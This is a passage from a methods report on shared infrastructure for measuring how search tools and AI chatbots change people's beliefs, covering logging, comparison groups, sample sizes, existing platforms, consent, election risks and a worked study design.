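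### Logs, outcomes and comparison groups

The logs should record everything each person saw, in the same units for every tool, so that researchers can compare exposure. LISP also records when people stop searching and lets them say why.

Every study would ask the same core questions about how likely certain claims are to be true, how strongly participants favour a related policy or choice, and how sure they are. Participants would answer before the task, right after it and a month later. Researchers need a common delay to compare how quickly effects fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. In the experiments that pitted AI against elite debaters, 14% remained after five to ten months. Both figures could reflect the same gradual decline, or the topics and models could explain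 the difference.

People who come back for a follow-up may also differ from those who don't. In their study of unfolding conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues checked for this by giving more weight to returning participants who resembled those who had dropped out. A shared analysis script could run the same check in every study.

At least two comparison groups are worth the expense in most studies. One does an unrelated task, which shows how much answers change when people are asked twice. The other reads a saved passage on the topic. Without this second group, a study can't separate the effect of conversing from the effect of the arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The saved passage also helps with comparisons over time, because its wording stays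 the same. If its effect changes from one year to the next, the change must come from the participants or from what they already know.

A standard preregistration form would help most when news breaks. Costello and colleagues didn't preregister their experiment on the attempt on Trump's life, but with a standing protocol they could have registered everything except the event in advance. Open data lets other people redo the analysis, as Epstein and Robertson's vote counts did.

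### Ageing topics, copyright and withdrawn models

Using the same fixed set of documents on a topic makes studies comparable, but the documents become outdated. LISP's documents are online debate posts collected in mid-2019, and participants today know things about many of those subjects that the posts don't mention. Models also learn published documents during training, so a chatbot in a later study is more likely to answer from memory.

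The workable answer is to rotate topics and keep the documents for current ones private. An infrastructure might have 24 topics in use and each year publish eight and replace them with new ones. The 16 topics that carry over link one year's results to the next. If each topic has 40 documents, at least two people have to read and rate 320 new documents a year. Outsiders can't inspect a topic while it is private, so a few independent reviewers would need access. Including private documents in a prompt to a company's model also discloses them to the company. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues recommend agreements under which the company neither keeps the inputs nor trains on them.

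Copyright makes it hard to share test materials openly. Researchers generally can't republish newspaper articles without permission, and a list of web addresses is a poor substitute because pages change and disappear. Researchers can use texts under open licences, such as Wikipedia articles, but these leave out much of what people read. They can pay publishers for a licence, but it may expire. Or they can write invented texts, which anyone can share but which readers have no stake in. *The Archive Query Log* (2023) offers a partial alternative, with millions of archived search results pages and the files needed to display them again in a browser. These suit studies of what people conclude from a results page, but not studies in which people open the articles.

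Companies also withdraw or update the models they host, sometimes in the middle of a study. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, can serve as a fixed reference, but it needs suitable hardware, and after a few years it will be a poor guide to the products people use. Even current models differ in how persuasive they are. When Chen and colleagues tested seven in the same persuasion experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

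Researchers can therefore run the reference model alongside current products in every round. In an invented example, the reference model shifts beliefs by 6 points in one round and a company's chatbot shifts them by 9. Two years later, the reference model shifts them by 4 points and the company's new chatbot by 8. The effect of the company's chatbot has fallen, but its ratio to the reference model's effect has risen from 1.5 to 2. Beliefs were probably harder to shift in the second round, because of the participants or topics, and the new chatbot is more persuasive than the old one. This assumes that whatever made beliefs harder to shift reduced both models' effects by the same proportion.

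### How many people a study needs

For two arms of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d. If researchers also measure beliefs beforehand, and those answers have a correlation of r with the later ones, they can multiply n by 1 − r².

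| Effect (d) | No baseline measure | Baseline correlated at 0.8 | Baseline correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 121 | 44 | 23 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 141 | 75 |
| 0.034 | about 13,600 | about 4,900 | about 2,600 |

The top row is the effect Kalla found for one overt conversation, and the bottom row is the effect for eight weeks of covert argument. An experiment that could easily detect the first effect would have almost no chance of detecting the second.

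A correlation of 0.9 is hard to reach with one question, because people answer somewhat differently each time. Averaging several questions helps. If four questions about the same belief correlate with each other at 0.7, their average has a reliability of (4 × 0.7) / (1 + 3 × 0.7), or about 0.90. Some people will also change their minds over eight weeks, which lowers the correlation.

The rule gives a minimum sample size. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations it requires 63 people per arm, but *Search or Chat?* planned for 101 because the researchers wanted 90% power and used a stricter significance level to allow for two hypotheses. Showing that two tools have practically the same effect takes more people. If the true difference is zero, a study needs about 1,700 people per arm to show that the difference is within ±0.10 standard deviations, or 620 if it adjusts for a baseline measure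 that correlates at 0.8 with the outcome.

Adding participants can't make up for having too few topics. Suppose an effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.10. With four topics, however many people take part, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below 0.10 / √4 = 0.05, which is larger than Kalla's covert effect.

### What already exists

Good tools already exist for putting a chatbot inside a survey. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues compared six of them in November 2026, including their own Simple Chat. Four worked only with OpenAI's models. Simple Chat also works with other companies' models and open-weight models, and can limit how many messages each participant sends. The researchers rebuilt two published experiments with it but collected no data, so nobody yet knows whether the original results would hold in the new interface. *The Political Ideology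 of Large Language Models* (2025) released another toolkit, which can use a different model for each question. The features listed for the six tools do not include a document collection or a search index.

UXLab, the open-source platform described in *From SERPs to Agents* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026), comes closer to a complete system. It can run a search engine, a RAG chatbot and an agent as arms of one study, and can pause for days before a follow-up. It saves all of a study's settings in one file, but the search engine or model may belong to an outside company. The paper's claim that others can use the file to replicate a study identically is therefore too strong. The demonstration had only eight participants. An older tool called SCAMP, described in *Searchers Seeking* (2014), also depended on outside services such as Bing.

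LISP is the best existing model for the documents and search. It has 226,468 short arguments on 26 debated topics, a fixed ranking method and public logs from 61 students. But it has no chatbot, and the students reported only afterwards whether their stance had changed. *Search or Chat?* measured attitudes before and after, on a platform with both search and a chatbot, but its search results came live from Brave, so another team running the same code next year could show people different pages.

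| Platform | Fixed documents | Search | Chatbot | How it measures changes of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Chat | No | No | Yes | Through the host survey |
| UXLab | Researcher must supply them | Yes | Yes | Through its own questionnaires |
| LISP | Yes | Yes | No | One question afterwards |
| *Search or Chat?* | No | Yes | Yes | Before and after |

The obvious next step is to connect LISP's documents and index to UXLab and add a downloadable model and a standard set of belief questions. A mock social-media feed, like the simulated Twitter in Epstein's experiments, could use the same design, with the order of posts in place of a ranking.

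Two larger projects measure other things. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour in 48,540 conversations with simulated users. The public can read the transcripts behind each score. A language model scored the conversations and agreed with the majority of expert reviewers in 83.3% of the cases they checked. Because its users are simulated, ImpactBench can detect that a chatbot flatters users but can't measure how the flattery affects people's beliefs.

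FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University, plans to observe thousands of people using commercial AI systems. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the forum's proposed testing sandbox, which logs each session and runs the same tasks through scripted chats for comparison. For risky subjects, it substitutes similar but harmless tasks. Participants describe what they did with the AI, including when they ignored it or gave up, but the sandbox doesn't measure the participants themselves. Adding belief questions before and after each task would make it far more useful for measuring how AI changes beliefs.

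*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives a rule for interpreting results from such platforms. It lists fifteen kinds of evidence, and a claim about real-world use can be no stronger than the weakest kind it needs. The paper's examples include driving and industrial control, but the rule transfers well to studies of belief. A claim that a chatbot will change an election needs evidence about votes, however strong the evidence that the chatbot immediately shifts opinion.

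### Consent, correction and elections

Researchers sometimes have to withhold the purpose of a persuasion experiment, but they can usually tell participants more than they do. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues offer sample wording that tells participants they will chat with an AI, that its answers may be wrong, and where their messages go. A persuasion study could add that some people will see one-sided information and that everyone will get an explanation at the end. This might make participants suspicious, although in *Just the Facts* the debunking dialogue worked almost as well when people knew that the AI would try to change their minds. An ethics committee has to approve any study that hides the use of AI or otherwise deceives people before it starts.

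*How Far Did They Go?* analyses what was left of an experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where posters mark replies that changed their view. Outside researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts that debated people there, and stopped after a public backlash. The setting was more realistic than any mock forum, but the people in it had not agreed to take part.

At the end of a study, researchers should tell participants what was false or one-sided, correct it, and ask the belief questions again to check that the correction worked. When Costello and colleagues corrected a model's false claims about conspiracy theories, the correction worked, at least immediately afterward.

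Researchers who correct a false belief straight away can no longer measure how long the original effect lasts, but waiting until the follow-up leaves people misinformed for a month. Waiting seems acceptable when the belief is about an invented drug or a trivial question. When it is about vaccines or personal debt, researchers should correct people at once and use the follow-up to find out whether the correction lasted.

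Open data needs privacy protections too, because people tell chatbots private things. Simple Chat stores every message exactly as typed and deletes nothing automatically. Researchers should ask participants for permission to share transcripts, remove identifying details, and release the most sensitive transcripts only to researchers who agree to protect them.

Experiments during live elections have higher stakes because participants may act on what they read. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the US think tank AEI, researchers assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The researchers repeated the experiment during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

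Assigning equal numbers of people to each candidate partly cancels the shifts, but the two sides may not be equally persuasive, as the rankings for Gillard and Abbott showed. A few dozen votes could decide a town council seat, though not a national election. A sensible rule would exclude small or very close contests, forbid false claims, and require debriefing everyone before voting begins. Past elections are safer to use, but people care less about them.

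### A worked specification

Suppose a team wants to know whether slanted documents are more persuasive when presented through chat than as a list of links, and how much of that effect remains when people use an assistant at home.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Topics | Twelve everyday questions with mixed evidence, such as whether music helps people concentrate |
| Documents | Forty per topic under open licences, with dates and with ratings for stance and quality |
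| Tools | A list of links and an open-weight chatbot that share one retrieval system |
| Laboratory arms | Links or chat with balanced or slanted documents, plus an unrelated search |
| Outcomes | Belief in two claims per topic, attitude and confidence |
| Laboratory sample | 350 people per arm, 1,750 in total |
| Field arms | Ordinary assistant; assistant that uses slanted documents on the study topics; ordinary assistant plus one laboratory session |
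| Field sample | 700 people per arm, 2,100 in total, for eight weeks |

The main laboratory question is about an interaction, which needs twice as many people per arm as a simple difference of the same size. To detect an interaction of 0.20, the study needs 31.4 / 0.20², or 785 people per arm. Adjusting for a baseline that correlates at 0.8 with the outcome reduces this to 283. If the interaction also varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.10, the study needs about 340, so the team recruits 350 per arm. Participants answer again after a month and only then receive the correction. This delay is acceptable because the topics are trivial.

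All twelve topics are real because people using an assistant at home won't ask about invented ones. The team first runs a pilot to find out which questions people already bring to an assistant. Suppose 40% of users raise at least one of the twelve topics within eight weeks. Two weeks before the study starts, the team asks participants what they believe about all twelve as part of a longer questionnaire, so that the survey is less likely to prompt them to raise those topics with the assistant.

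The field arms follow Kalla's design with two changes. The main analysis covers only people who raise a study topic, and uses their beliefs about the first one they raise. The arms stay comparable because people raise the topic before the assistant treats anyone differently. In the third arm, the laboratory session takes place a few days after someone first raises a topic, and covers that topic. Its effect then has about as long to fade as that of the slanted assistant. (People who never raise a topic get a session on a random one, which shows whether they are easier to persuade.)

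To detect a field effect of 0.15 with a baseline correlated at 0.8, the team needs about 251 people per arm who raise a topic. If each arm starts with 700 people and 40 percent of them raise a topic, that gives 280, or 252 after a tenth drop out. The team tells participants in the consent form that some versions of the assistant may draw on a one-sided selection of accurate documents, and gives everyone the correction straight after the final survey.

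The team can then divide the field effect by the laboratory effect. If the slanted assistant moved people by 0.15 and the laboratory session by 0.30, half of the laboratory effect would remain in ordinary use among people who asked. The average over all users, including the 60% who never asked, would be 20%. The equivalent figure in Kalla's experiment is 0.034 / 0.36, or about 9%.

With 252 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the field effect would run from about 0.05 to 0.25, so the true share among people who asked could be from about 15% to 85%. Halving that interval would take four times as many people. Several teams could instead run the same field arms on different topics and pool their results, which would also show whether one ratio applies to more than one kind of question.
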